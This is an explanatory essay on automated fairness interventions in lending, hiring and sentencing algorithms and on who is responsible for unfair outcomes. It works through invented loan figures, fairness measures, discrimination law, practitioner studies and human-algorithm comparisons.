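# Automated fairness tools and human judgement: who is responsible for the outcome?

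## What fairness tools do and what responsibility means

Banks, employers, welfare agencies and courts use algorithms to predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another offence, and these predictions can put one group at a disadvantage compared with another. An automated fairness intervention, or fairness tool, is software that changes the training data, the model or its outputs to improve a chosen measure of fairness between groups. An organisation can rely on such a tool, leave fairness to the judgement of its staff, or combine the two. With any of these approaches, people may later ask who is responsible for a result that still looks unfair.

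Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a model and finds that it rejects good borrowers from group B more often than good borrowers from group A. The bank buys a correction tool, but a year later group B still accounts for far more than its share of the rejections. The software company points out that the tool meets every term of the contract. The bank says it bought the tool in good faith and had a loan officer review every decision. The loan officer says she followed recommendations the software had already corrected, and all three could be telling the truth.

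The case is easier to follow with invented figures. This example assumes a difference in repayment between the groups, though in a real bank one would want to know its cause.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved before the correction | 760 | 435 |
| Of these, would repay | 720 | 375 |
| Approved after the correction | 760 | 550 |
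| Of these, would repay | 720 | 450 |

### Where a tool can act

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that deleting the column that records each applicant's group does not fix unfairness, because other facts in the file, such as the language someone speaks at home, predict the group nearly as well. The corrections described here therefore use the group label at some stage.

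Engineers can start by changing the training data. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) describes methods that change the labels of borderline cases, sample each group more carefully, or give some records more weight than others. Suppose the bank uses weighting, and its past loans show the same repayment rates as the table. If repayment were unrelated to group, repaid loans to group B would make up 32.5% of all records (half the borrowers times the overall repayment rate of 65%), but they make up only 25%. Each repaid loan to group B therefore gets a weight of 32.5/25 = 1.3, and each defaulted loan to group B gets 17.5/25 = 0.7. With weights calculated the same way for group A, both groups repay at 65% in the weighted data used to train the model. According to the survey, however, engineers have little control over how much such changes to the data affect the finished model.

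Engineers can also intervene during training. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the example of an adversarial model, a second model that predicts the applicant's group from the loan model's output. In a simple version, training minimises

(error in predicting repayment) − λ × (adversary's error in predicting the group)

so that the loan model scores well when it predicts repayment accurately and its output gives little away about the group. The number λ sets how much accuracy the bank will give up for this, and somebody has to choose it.

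The remaining option keeps the model as it is and changes how its outputs are used. Say the bank used to approve everyone with a score above 600. The tool keeps that cut-off for group A and lowers it to 570 for group B. This correction, shown in the table, produces 115 more approvals in group B, 75 for people who would repay and 40 for people who would not.

Which of these methods a bank can use depends on what it has access to. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) explains that correcting the data requires the training data but not necessarily the model, correcting during training requires the model itself, and most output corrections work with any model. To set its cut-offs, the bank needs past data on scores, groups and repayment; to apply them, it needs only each applicant's score and group. A bank that buys a finished model may be able to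 change only the cut-offs. Most research has been on methods other than output correction. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 341 publications, of which 212 deal with correction during training, 123 with correcting the data and 56 with correcting outputs (some deal with more than one).

### Measures of fairness

A fairness tool improves whichever measure its makers or buyers chose. In the formulas below, P(approved | A) means the share of applicants in group A whom the bank approves.

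Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

After the correction, the approval rates are 76% and 55%, so the bank falls well short of equal rates. Hardt and colleagues think this is the wrong target. A bank could meet it by choosing carefully in group A and approving people more or less at random in group B, as long as the percentages matched. A perfect predictor would miss the target, because it would approve exactly the 800 people in group A and the 500 in group B who would repay. To bring group B up to 76%, the bank would have to approve at least 260 people there who would default.

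They propose equal opportunity instead, which compares only the people who would repay:

P(approved | A, would repay) = P(approved | B, would repay)

Before the correction these rates were 90% and 75%. Now both are 90%. Equalised odds is stricter. It keeps that condition and adds the same one for people who would default:

P(approved | A, would default) = P(approved | B, would default)

The corrected model meets this too, at 20% in each group, but only because the invented figures allow it. With real scores, a single cut-off for each group may not be able to equalise both rates at an acceptable level. Under Hardt and colleagues' solution, the bank then sets two cut-offs for a group, approves everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and flips a weighted coin for the people in between. Equal opportunity alone can be met without this random step.

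The "80% rule" comes from US employment regulation and is a looser, one-sided relative of demographic parity. In guidelines on employee selection that date from 1978, the EEOC (2024), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, states that federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Where A is the group with the highest rate, an employer therefore wants

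P(selected | B) / P(selected | A) ≥ 0.8

Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. The EEOC wrote the rule for hiring, so it is only an analogy for a bank. Applied that way, the bank's ratio would be 55/76, or 72%, and it would need 58 more approvals in group B to pass.

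The 80% rule may not last much longer in the United States. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines from January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Researchers also use the 80% figure outside its legal setting. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, treat it as a rule of thumb and note that it may not suit the European Union.

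The software company is right that its tool works, if the contract specified equal opportunity or equalised odds. Group B's applicants are also right, because the bank rejects 450 of them and 240 people from group A, so group B makes up half the applicants but 65% of the rejections. A better tool would not remove the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a further measure, predictive parity, under which people with the same score must be equally likely to turn out as predicted. Among the bank's approved applicants, 95% in group A would repay and 82% in group B, so approval is a less reliable sign of repayment in group B. When repayment rates differ between groups, only a perfect predictor can satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds.

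Hardt and colleagues also concede that their measure, like demographic parity, is limited because it uses only statistics on groups, decisions and outcomes. One lender's model might use group membership directly, while another's uses income, which differs between the groups. The two models can produce identical statistics, in which case no test of this kind can tell them apart.

### The people involved

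The software company in this story is the provider, which builds or sells the system. The bank is the deployer, which uses the system to make decisions about people. A bank that builds its own tool is both. The loan officer is the operator, who sees the recommendation and makes, approves or reviews the individual decision. Departing from the recommendation is called an override. The applicant is the person the decision is about, and had no part in choosing the tool or the measure.

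How much the operator can do depends on where the bank places her in the decision process. Kaya and Bogers use a common three-way division. With a human in the loop, the operator takes part in every decision. They put recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex in this category because the recruiters assess the recommended candidates, search for others and decide whom to contact. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while the operator monitors it and steps in when needed. At the bank, she might review only the cases that the software flags. With the human out of the loop, the bank sends out decisions that no officer has seen, which leaves only the bank and the software company to hold responsible.

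Where there is an operator, the 115 extra approvals in group B are only recommendations until she signs them, and people respond to recommendations in different ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that one would accept from a person. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow algorithmic advice only when it fits one's beliefs or stereotypes. For example, an operator who doubted borrowers from group B could undo the correction by accepting the rejections and overriding the new approvals.

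### Five senses of "responsible"

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguishes eight notions of responsibility. Five matter for the bank: causing a result, having a task, being answerable, deserving blame or praise, and being legally liable.

Causing a result is the broadest kind of responsibility. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count someone as causally responsible if they were *a* cause, even if not the main one. Their test is whether the contribution was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. Take an applicant from group B who would have repaid but scored 560. Her score, the cut-off of 570, the bank's decision to use the system and the officer's signature together sufficed for a rejection, and the set would have been insufficient if any one of them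 were removed. So the company, the bank and the officer all helped to cause it. The applicant would also have been rejected without the tool, because the old cut-off was higher. The company's software was therefore part of the cause without making her worse off, which is a good reason not to infer blame from causation alone.

A task is something that comes with a role. Porter and colleagues propose that a task should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Suppose the bank told its officer to "catch unfair rejections". She sees one file at a time, so she can catch a misread payslip but not the gap between 76% and 55%, which doesn't show in any single file. Someone who sees the totals would have to catch that, and the bank may never have given anyone the job. *What's my role?* (2024) mentions this kind of failure, along with tasks that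 several people hold at once and tasks nobody communicated.

Being answerable means owing an explanation. If the applicant asks why the bank turned her down, the officer can explain why she accepted the recommendation, but she probably can't explain why the bank preferred equal opportunity to demographic parity. The bank has to justify that choice, and the company can explain how its software arrived at 570. Owing an explanation doesn't imply guilt, since the bank may have a good one.

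Blame requires more, on Porter and colleagues' account. A person deserves it only if they helped cause the result, could realistically have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe each other. The officer had no realistic control over the gap between the groups and could not reasonably have foreseen it, though she may have had both control and foresight over an obvious mistake in a file that she passed without checking properly. The manager who chose the measure could have calculated the 65% in advance, so whether he deserves blame depends on whether his choice was defensible, which people disagree about. The company would deserve some blame if it had promised that the gap in rejections would close. Praise raises similar questions, since somebody may deserve credit for the 75 additional good borrowers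 in group B who now get loans. There may also be cases where blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Deserving blame is also different from being blamed or feeling responsible. The officer might feel guilty about a disparity she could not have seen, or a newspaper might blame her for it, but neither would show that she deserved blame. Porter and colleagues hold that the software can cause results and have tasks but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. In their view, it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and no legal system treats it as a legal person. If the bank tells the applicant that the algorithm decided, it has named one cause of her rejection but still owes her a justification.

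Legal liability has its own rules. An employer can be vicariously liable, meaning liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer did not contribute to it. The law can also change while the facts stay the same. Disparate-impact liability applies to a practice that hits one group harder, whatever its intention. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the US consumer finance regulator removed this liability from the main federal rules on credit discrimination from 21 July 2026, though the courts may not accept the regulator's reading of the law. It remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). An American bank with approval rates of 76% and 55% for two groups might therefore face a claim over its mortgages but, in some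 states, not over its car loans, even if the same software, managers and officers handled both.

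## Finding the human choices inside an automated correction

Automating a correction moves judgement about fairness from individual cases to the design of the system. Someone has decided most of what the correction will do before the loan officer opens her first file. That judgement is easy to overlook because a decision about who gets loans can look like a default setting or a clause in a contract.

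A second invented example shows these decisions. Groups A and B again have 1,000 applicants each, but this time 700 in group A and 500 in group B would repay. With one cut-off for everyone, the bank approves 80% of these good borrowers in group A and 60% in group B. It can close this gap by lowering the cut-off for group B or raising it for group A.

| | One cut-off | B's cut-off lowered | A's cut-off raised |
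|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved, would repay | 560 | 560 | 420 |
| Group A: approved, would default | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Group B: approved, would repay | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Group B: approved, would default | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Good borrowers approved, A and B | 80%, 60% | 80%, 80% | 60%, 60% |
| Approval rate of B divided by that of A | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Approved applicants who would repay, A and B | 90%, 86% | 90%, 80% | 93%, 86% |

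Both corrections satisfy equal opportunity. With these figures they also satisfy equalised odds, because the bank approves would-be defaulters at equal rates too (20% in each group if it lowers B's cut-off, 10% if it raises A's). But they affect applicants very differently. Lowering B's cut-off gives loans to 150 more people in group B, of whom 100 repay and 50 default. Nobody in group A loses a loan. The bank loses money on the extra defaults, and the 50 borrowers may be left with debts and damaged credit records. Raising A's cut-off takes loans away from 170 people in group A, 140 of whom would have repaid, and gives no additional loans to group B. In either case, a manager could truthfully tell the board that the gap had fallen from 20 points to zero.

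The corrections also differ in whether they meet the 80% rule, which is again only an analogy from hiring. Raising A's cut-off narrowly fails, but the bank could then pass by rejecting another 13 people in group A, still without lending to anyone new in group B.

### The choices in order

The bank first has to choose which groups the tool compares. A tool that compares only A with B does nothing about a gap between older and younger applicants, or between women in group B and everyone else. Adding more groups helps only up to a point, and somebody has to decide where to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Hu that unless a score predicts perfectly, it can't mean the same thing for every group people belong to, even if it does for one pair, such as men and women.

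Next, the bank has to define the outcome, "would repay". It could count a borrower as a defaulter after one missed payment or after three, within a year or over the whole life of the loan, and the two groups may look more or less alike depending on the definition. A real bank also sees repayment only among people it lent to, so its figure for all applicants is an estimate. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) notes, citing earlier research, that practitioners often struggle to turn a real-world fairness question into one they can measure.

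The bank must then choose a fairness measure, and here it chose equal opportunity. Neither correction would have satisfied demographic parity, because the two groups' approval rates still differ, at 62% and 50% after lowering B's cut-off and 45% and 35% after raising A's.

The fourth choice is how much accuracy to give up, and it hides another one, which is what to count as accuracy. If every correct decision counts equally, the bank gets 1,550 of its 2,000 decisions right with a single cut-off, 1,600 after lowering B's and 1,440 after raising A's. On this count, lowering B's cut-off costs no accuracy at all. But a bank doesn't regard a rejected good borrower and an approved defaulter as equally expensive mistakes. Suppose that a repaid loan earns it $1,000 and a default costs it $4,000:

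- One cut-off: 860 × $1,000 − 110 × $4,000 = $420,000
- B's cut-off lowered: 960 × $1,000 − 160 × $4,000 = $320,000
- A's cut-off raised: 720 × $1,000 − 80 × $4,000 = $400,000

If the software can satisfy equal opportunity only by lowering group B's cut-off or raising group A's, it will lower B's when the bank sets it to maximise correct decisions and raise A's when the bank sets it to maximise profit. Raising A's cut-off turns away 140 good borrowers and helps nobody in group B. If a default costs less than $3,000, however, lowering B's cut-off becomes the more profitable option. Whoever estimates that cost in the finance department can therefore determine which group's cut-off moves, and may never have heard of the fairness tool.

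It is therefore worth deciding separately who may lose. The bank could require that good borrowers in both groups do no worse than before, which would rule out raising group A's cut-off. There are philosophical grounds for something like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. If group B is disadvantaged, their view supports lowering its cut-off, which raises accuracy for group B from 75% to 80% and leaves group A at 80%. But this costs the bank $100,000, and the software can't determine whether that is reasonable.

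Finally, somebody has to decide when to check the results again. Suppose the bank lowers B's cut-off, and a year later a large employer closes, so that only 400 of the 1,000 applicants in group B would repay. If the bank still approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of would-be defaulters, it now approves 440 people in group B. Equal opportunity still holds, but the approval ratio has dropped from 0.81 to 0.71 even though nobody changed the tool. A bank that checks only equal opportunity would miss this drop, and a bank that checks nothing would miss even a worse change.

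### Why the measures conflict

In the table, the share of approved applicants who repay differs between the groups whichever correction the bank uses. This is the conflict between predictive parity and equalised odds again. As the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, a dispute about COMPAS led Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Chouldechova, to prove that conflict. COMPAS is an algorithm that predicts reoffending, and many US courts use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But it met predictive parity, the measure its makers used, because Black and white people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

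The bank's figures show how the conflict arises. The share of approved applicants who repay is

(repayment rate × approval rate of repayers) / (repayment rate × approval rate of repayers + default rate × approval rate of defaulters)

After the bank lowers B's cut-off, this gives

- Group A: (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 90%
- Group B: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

The approval rates, 0.8 and 0.2, are the same in both lines, so the results differ only because the repayment and default rates differ. The two shares would match if the bank approved no defaulters, because the last term would then be zero, but no real lender manages that. The bank could instead try to raise group B's share to 90% while still approving 400 good borrowers there. It would need a model accurate enough to approve only about 43 of B's 500 would-be defaulters. A would-be defaulter would then have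 a 20% chance of a loan in group A but about a 9% chance in group B, which violates equalised odds.

A tool can calculate the size of this conflict, but the data do not determine which side should give way. Even the principle of treating like cases alike supports both. If two people are alike because both would repay, they should have the same chance of approval, which is the idea behind equal opportunity. If they are alike because they have the same score, that score should be equally good evidence about each of them, which is the idea behind predictive parity. Hedden, one of the philosophers the encyclopedia discusses, thinks only a version of the second idea is necessary for fairness. Babic and Johnson King ask whether the decision-maker cares equally about each group, and look for evidence in the ratio of wrongful rejections to wrongful approvals. After the bank lowers B's cut-off, it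 wrongly rejects 140 people and wrongly approves 60 in group A, against 100 and 100 in group B. They would see this difference as early evidence of unfairness, although equalised odds shows none.

A designer could give each measure a weight and let the software find the best compromise. This would be convenient, but the designer would still be making a moral choice by setting the weights, and an applicant would find them harder to understand than a plain statement of which measure the bank preferred.

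Green and Hu object that people read too much into the result. They write that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They have a point, since the result takes the groups' repayment rates as given. If borrowers in group B default more often because the bank charges them higher interest, the bank could charge them less. Changing the cut-off would not do that. But a bank that must send out decisions this week still has to choose a measure.

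### Can software apply discrimination law?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that a developer cannot simply program the legal test for discrimination under European Union law. To bring a case, a claimant has to show that a particular harm has occurred or is likely, that it falls significantly on a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with what happens to others in a similar situation. The organisation can then try to justify its practice or refute the claim.

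Each of those steps involves a decision that the legislation leaves to judges. In the bank's case, a court might compare everyone in group B with everyone in group A, or only people with similar incomes. It would then have to decide how large a gap is too large. The law sets no general threshold, and according to Wachter and colleagues the answer depends on the kind of harm, whether it affects a minority and whether the gap reflects a systemic injustice in the country concerned. They call this approach "contextual equality" and stress that legislators intentionally wrote general rules so that courts could adapt them. Software that applies a test to thousands of applicants seems to need a fixed rule, so a developer who writes one measure and one threshold into the code takes over a decision that the law gives to a court.

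They also doubt that courts can easily correct the developer afterwards. An employee can often see who else got promoted, but someone who never saw a job advertisement has nothing to compare and may not suspect discrimination. Judges have also relied on examining the parts of a complicated system separately, as was possible with the policies in a Hungarian public housing case. This may not be possible with a complex machine learning model.

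The standards behind human judgement can be at least as hard to see as those behind an automated correction. A loan officer who decides file by file applies some idea of fairness, but she may be unable to state it, and nobody can rerun it on last year's applicants. When the decision rests on a written measure and two cut-offs, anyone with the data can work out who lost out. In a related argument, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) write in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that best practices and formal guidelines for algorithmic systems give people a baseline for spotting departures from what they were told to expect, and for contesting a particular use. They add that such standards do not guarantee accountability by themselves.

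Wachter and colleagues accept part of this reply. They worry that a wholly flexible standard favours "would-be discriminators", who can pick whichever measure makes them look best. They therefore propose that everyone report the same baseline statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and leave its interpretation to the courts. It compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the approvals, among people who are similar in some relevant respect such as income. Without the income condition, the bank's figures come out like this:

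| | B's share of rejections | B's share of approvals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 63% | 36% | 27 points |
| B's cut-off lowered | 57% | 45% | 12 points |
| A's cut-off raised | 54% | 44% | 10 points |

Raising A's cut-off looks slightly better than lowering B's by this statistic, but slightly worse by the approval ratio. A common baseline is useful because it makes it harder to choose a statistic just because its result is flattering. Somebody still has to check who got loans and decide in which respects people count as similar.

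The reply is right about what explicit measures make possible, but people can use them only if they have access. Wachter and colleagues expect some organisations to withhold evidence to protect their intellectual property or avoid being sued. Openness can also deter an organisation from making a correction at all. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), by Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, a developer says that a company would find it hard to admit publicly to corrections that flip some of a model's outputs, and asks "how would society react to it?" The worry has some legal basis, since Balayn and colleagues describe separate cut-offs for separate groups as direct discrimination. On that view, both of the bank's corrections could be unlawful in Europe.

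Saying only that the bank satisfies equal opportunity would not help a challenger much either, because both corrections satisfy it. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that moral assumptions often remain implicit in fairness measures and in legal reasoning. To make the choice open to challenge, the bank would have to publish the alternative it rejected and its reasons.

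### What practitioners do with fairness toolkits

All this assumes that someone in the organisation knows there is a choice. Many developers encounter these measures through a fairness toolkit, a package of ready-made code for measuring and correcting gaps between groups. Two of the best known are Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360.

Balayn and colleagues studied how toolkits affect their users' thinking. In 2022 they interviewed 30 machine learning practitioners, 20 of whom had used one of the two toolkits before. Each practitioner planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers to fairness methods then had a tutorial on one toolkit and did a second task, predicting how much medical care people would use.

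The toolkits helped the newcomers, who did not readily discuss fairness before the tutorial but afterwards discussed who might suffer from the model's outputs and how to trade one measure against another. But 12 of the 30 practitioners relied on the toolkits uncritically: six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with moderate experience and two of the eleven with the most. They ran every available measure without considering what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once certain values, often picked arbitrarily, looked good enough. One participant said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox". Only a fifth of the participants mentioned the risk that the data would change after launch, which was the problem the bank had when the employer closed.

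How people had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. Half of those who had learned the measures mainly from code looked at all of them without thinking about what they meant. The ten who had discussed the subject with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines all judged the measures by the case at hand. The numbers are small, and people who seek out such discussions may be more critical to begin with. The interviews may also have changed how participants thought about fairness, since some newcomers gave more credit to the interviewer's questions than to the toolkit. That would fit the general finding that people became aware of fairness through the code and came to think about which kind they wanted through conversation.

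Few participants could say who in their organisation was responsible for harms. Some thought it should be the developers, who know the system best. Others named managers, the people who had ordered the model, or an ethics committee. Developers could often point out a harm, but the people who had ordered the model had the final say on using it. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn, 2025) again found no common standard in what developers worried about or did.

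The toolkits offer little help with this. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies. Several describe fairness as both a social and a technical problem and instruct users to consult the people affected. But they mostly support technical work by individual developers and data scientists, and give little advice on how to find the people affected or what to do if a manager disagrees. A data scientist at the bank could learn from such a toolkit how to lower a cut-off, but not how to persuade the finance department to pay $100,000 for it.

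One of the 27, Audit-AI, takes its standard from the US employment guidelines that contain the 80% rule. Wong and colleagues point out that the tool does not address whether this definition of fairness suits other settings. The federal government also plans to withdraw parts of those guidelines, so somebody now has to decide whether a test in the code still makes sense when its legal source changes.

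Wong and colleagues collected their toolkits in 2021, and there are many more now. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI systems and interviewed 35 people who do or support such audits. They found many tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for changes. The bank would therefore find the most tools for the stage after someone has decided which gap to measure.

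The most recent overview, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, reviews 161 studies of practitioners. Few practitioners knew the open-source toolkits before 2022, but studies since 2023 describe people using them routinely and adapting them to their own work. Some teams now also think about bias when they first define the problem. However, practitioners still confuse measures such as disparate impact and equal opportunity, and most tools still focus on a model's outputs rather than on earlier choices such as what to predict. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

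The review is good evidence of what practitioners say but weaker evidence of results, because 106 of its 161 studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. It also isn't entirely independent of the checkbox study, because it includes that study and Balayn worked on both. It shows that toolkits have spread faster than the understanding of what they measure, but it can't show how often this has led a company to pick the wrong correction.

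### Passing responsibility along the supply chain

The people who make these choices may also work for different organisations. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Developers usually divide software into modules so that each can work on one part without knowing the details of the rest. Widder and Nafus found that participants often divided responsibility in the same way, acknowledging that harms occur but thinking that dealing with them was someone else's job.

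Whom participants held responsible depended on their own role. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer uses it to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another had built demonstrations of machine translation from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because others had written it, or for biased translations, because the client who deployed the service would have final responsibility. A technical lead at a virtual reality company, who worked closer to the users, was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the customers. Widder and Nafus say these remarks felt like statements of fact rather than excuses.

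The same division of labour could easily produce the worse of the bank's two corrections. Suppose the developers of an open-source library let users choose what to maximise. The provider sets this to profit because its clients are banks and that is what they usually want. The bank's data team runs the test it has, which checks that equal opportunity holds. The software raises A's cut-off, and the bank turns away 140 good borrowers for nothing, although nobody in this chain decided that it should.

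*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, where poor records make it hard to find where the failure occurred or who could repair it. *No One to Blame* (2026) says accountability can weaken in the same way inside one organisation when several teams or levels of management share it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also describes people taking responsibility only for the components they control, but it relies on Widder and Nafus for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. Widder and Nafus's interviews were not specifically about fairness tools, and they found participants partly through their own contacts.

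Some of the people interviewed did not pass the problem on. One company cancelled a contract after reports that the customer was using its software unethically. In another case, a client asked an engineer's team for what it called "object tracking". The engineer looked through the training videos, saw garment workers whose day ran from six in the morning to nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person on the team who had looked at the data.

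## Testing whether the algorithm, the person or both decide more fairly

A bank can pick the better of two corrections and still not know whether its lending will become fairer, because the loan officer makes the final decision and may follow the software for some applicants but not for others. Researchers have studied this by comparing what people decide alone, what they decide with an algorithm's advice, and what the algorithm would have decided by itself. The evidence here comes from recruiting, criminal courts and child protection. The algorithms made ordinary predictions or recommendations and were not fairness tools, so people might treat a corrected recommendation differently.

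### Recruiters at Jobindex

Recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex find candidates for employers by searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 people recommended by an algorithm, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters checked the recommendations and then searched for more people in 37,070 of these jobs, and skipped the list and only searched in the other 21,695. They contacted about 23 people per job on average.

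Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by dividing the rate at which women with a CV online reached a given stage by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio below 1 means that women reached the stage less often. They call the measure conditional demographic parity, but it amounts to ordinary demographic parity because they counted everyone with a CV online, qualified for the job or not. Jobindex stopped asking people for their gender in 2021, so Kaya and Bogers inferred it from first names for many candidates. The trends were the same when they used only people who had stated their gender.

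| Stage | Recruiter alone | Algorithm alone | Recruiter and algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 recommendations | – | 0.642 | 0.659 |
| Top of the list | – | 0.699 | 0.710 |
| CVs the recruiter viewed | 0.687 | – | 0.734 |
| CVs the recruiter clicked on | 0.693 | – | 0.783 |
| People the recruiter contacted | 0.813 | – | 0.854 |
| Number of jobs | 21,695 | 58,765 | 37,070 |

The "top of the list" contains as many names as the recruiter ended up contacting for that job. It stands for what would have happened if Jobindex had let the software contact people automatically. In that case women would have heard from Jobindex at about 70% of the rate for men. Recruiters working alone reached 81%, and recruiters who had checked the list reached 85%. (The text of the study gives the difference between these last two as 0.063, but the averages in its table differ by 0.041.)

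The most reliable comparison covers the 37,070 jobs where recruiters checked the algorithm's list. For these jobs, the ratio was 0.710 at the top of the list and 0.854 among the people the recruiters contacted, so on this measure the recruiters clearly improved on the algorithm.

It is less clear that the algorithm improved on the recruiters, because nobody assigned jobs at random to one way of working. Recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the list, often based on its industry and how hard it seemed to fill. If they tended to skip the list for construction jobs, for example, the ratio for recruiters working alone would be lower however good the list was.

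We can estimate how much this matters because the algorithm produced a list for every job, including those where the recruiter ignored it. The top of the list had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters checked it and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they skipped it. The algorithm worked the same way throughout, so this difference of about 0.03 probably reflects the jobs themselves. If the mix of jobs affected the recruiters' own choices equally, it would account for most of their apparent gain of 0.041 from using the list. This calculation is rough, but it is a good reason to treat the benefit of combining algorithm and recruiter as unproven.

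Kaya and Bogers are more optimistic, partly because of what recruiters did after looking at the list. The people these recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. Those they then found through their own searches had a ratio of 0.876, compared with 0.813 for recruiters who never looked at the list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that seeing the recommendations improved the later searches, though they could not establish how. Another possibility is that the list had already supplied many of the suitable men, leaving a higher proportion of women among the people still to find.

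Kaya and Bogers also note that the ratio rises at each step from viewing a CV to clicking on it to contacting the person. They suggest that recruiters may be aiming for a diverse shortlist, consciously or not. The search results hide names, photos and gender, so recruiters would have to rely on other clues. The ratio also rose over the 27 months when recruiters used the list. Kaya and Bogers think recruiters may have learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio at the top of the list rose too, although Jobindex never retrained the algorithm, so part of the change may reflect who was in the database.

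The averages hide large differences between occupations. Kaya and Bogers compared men and women within each of 87 job categories and found that recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men in 13 of them. In childcare, women had 64% of the CVs, but recruiters contacted them at 73% of the rate for men. In executive management, where men had 75% of the CVs, recruiters contacted women at 1.39 times the rate for men. Differences between individual recruiters explained less than 3% of the variation, perhaps because the recruiters all use the same search engine.

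Fairer lists did not seem to be of lower quality. Candidates responded positively slightly more often for jobs where the ratio was higher, although the relationship was very weak. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so nobody can say whether more women got jobs. Kaya works for Jobindex, and both authors stress that the results may not apply to other companies or countries.

### Judges and risk scores

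Discretion had less welcome effects in some American courts. In 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail for anyone who scored below a cut-off, but judges could ignore the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared sentences before and after the change, using defendants who were not eligible for the score as a control group.

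Judges took the score into account. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those just above it. Still, judges followed the recommendation for an alternative sentence in only 44% of cases.

The score favoured white defendants. Among people for whom the guidelines recommended prison, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to count as low-risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. The score used previous imprisonment, employment and marital status, but not race. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing changed across the state, although they could not rule out that Black defendants' sentences had become up to 12% longer relative to white defendants'. But disparities widened in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because of the scores themselves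 and partly because judges there were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

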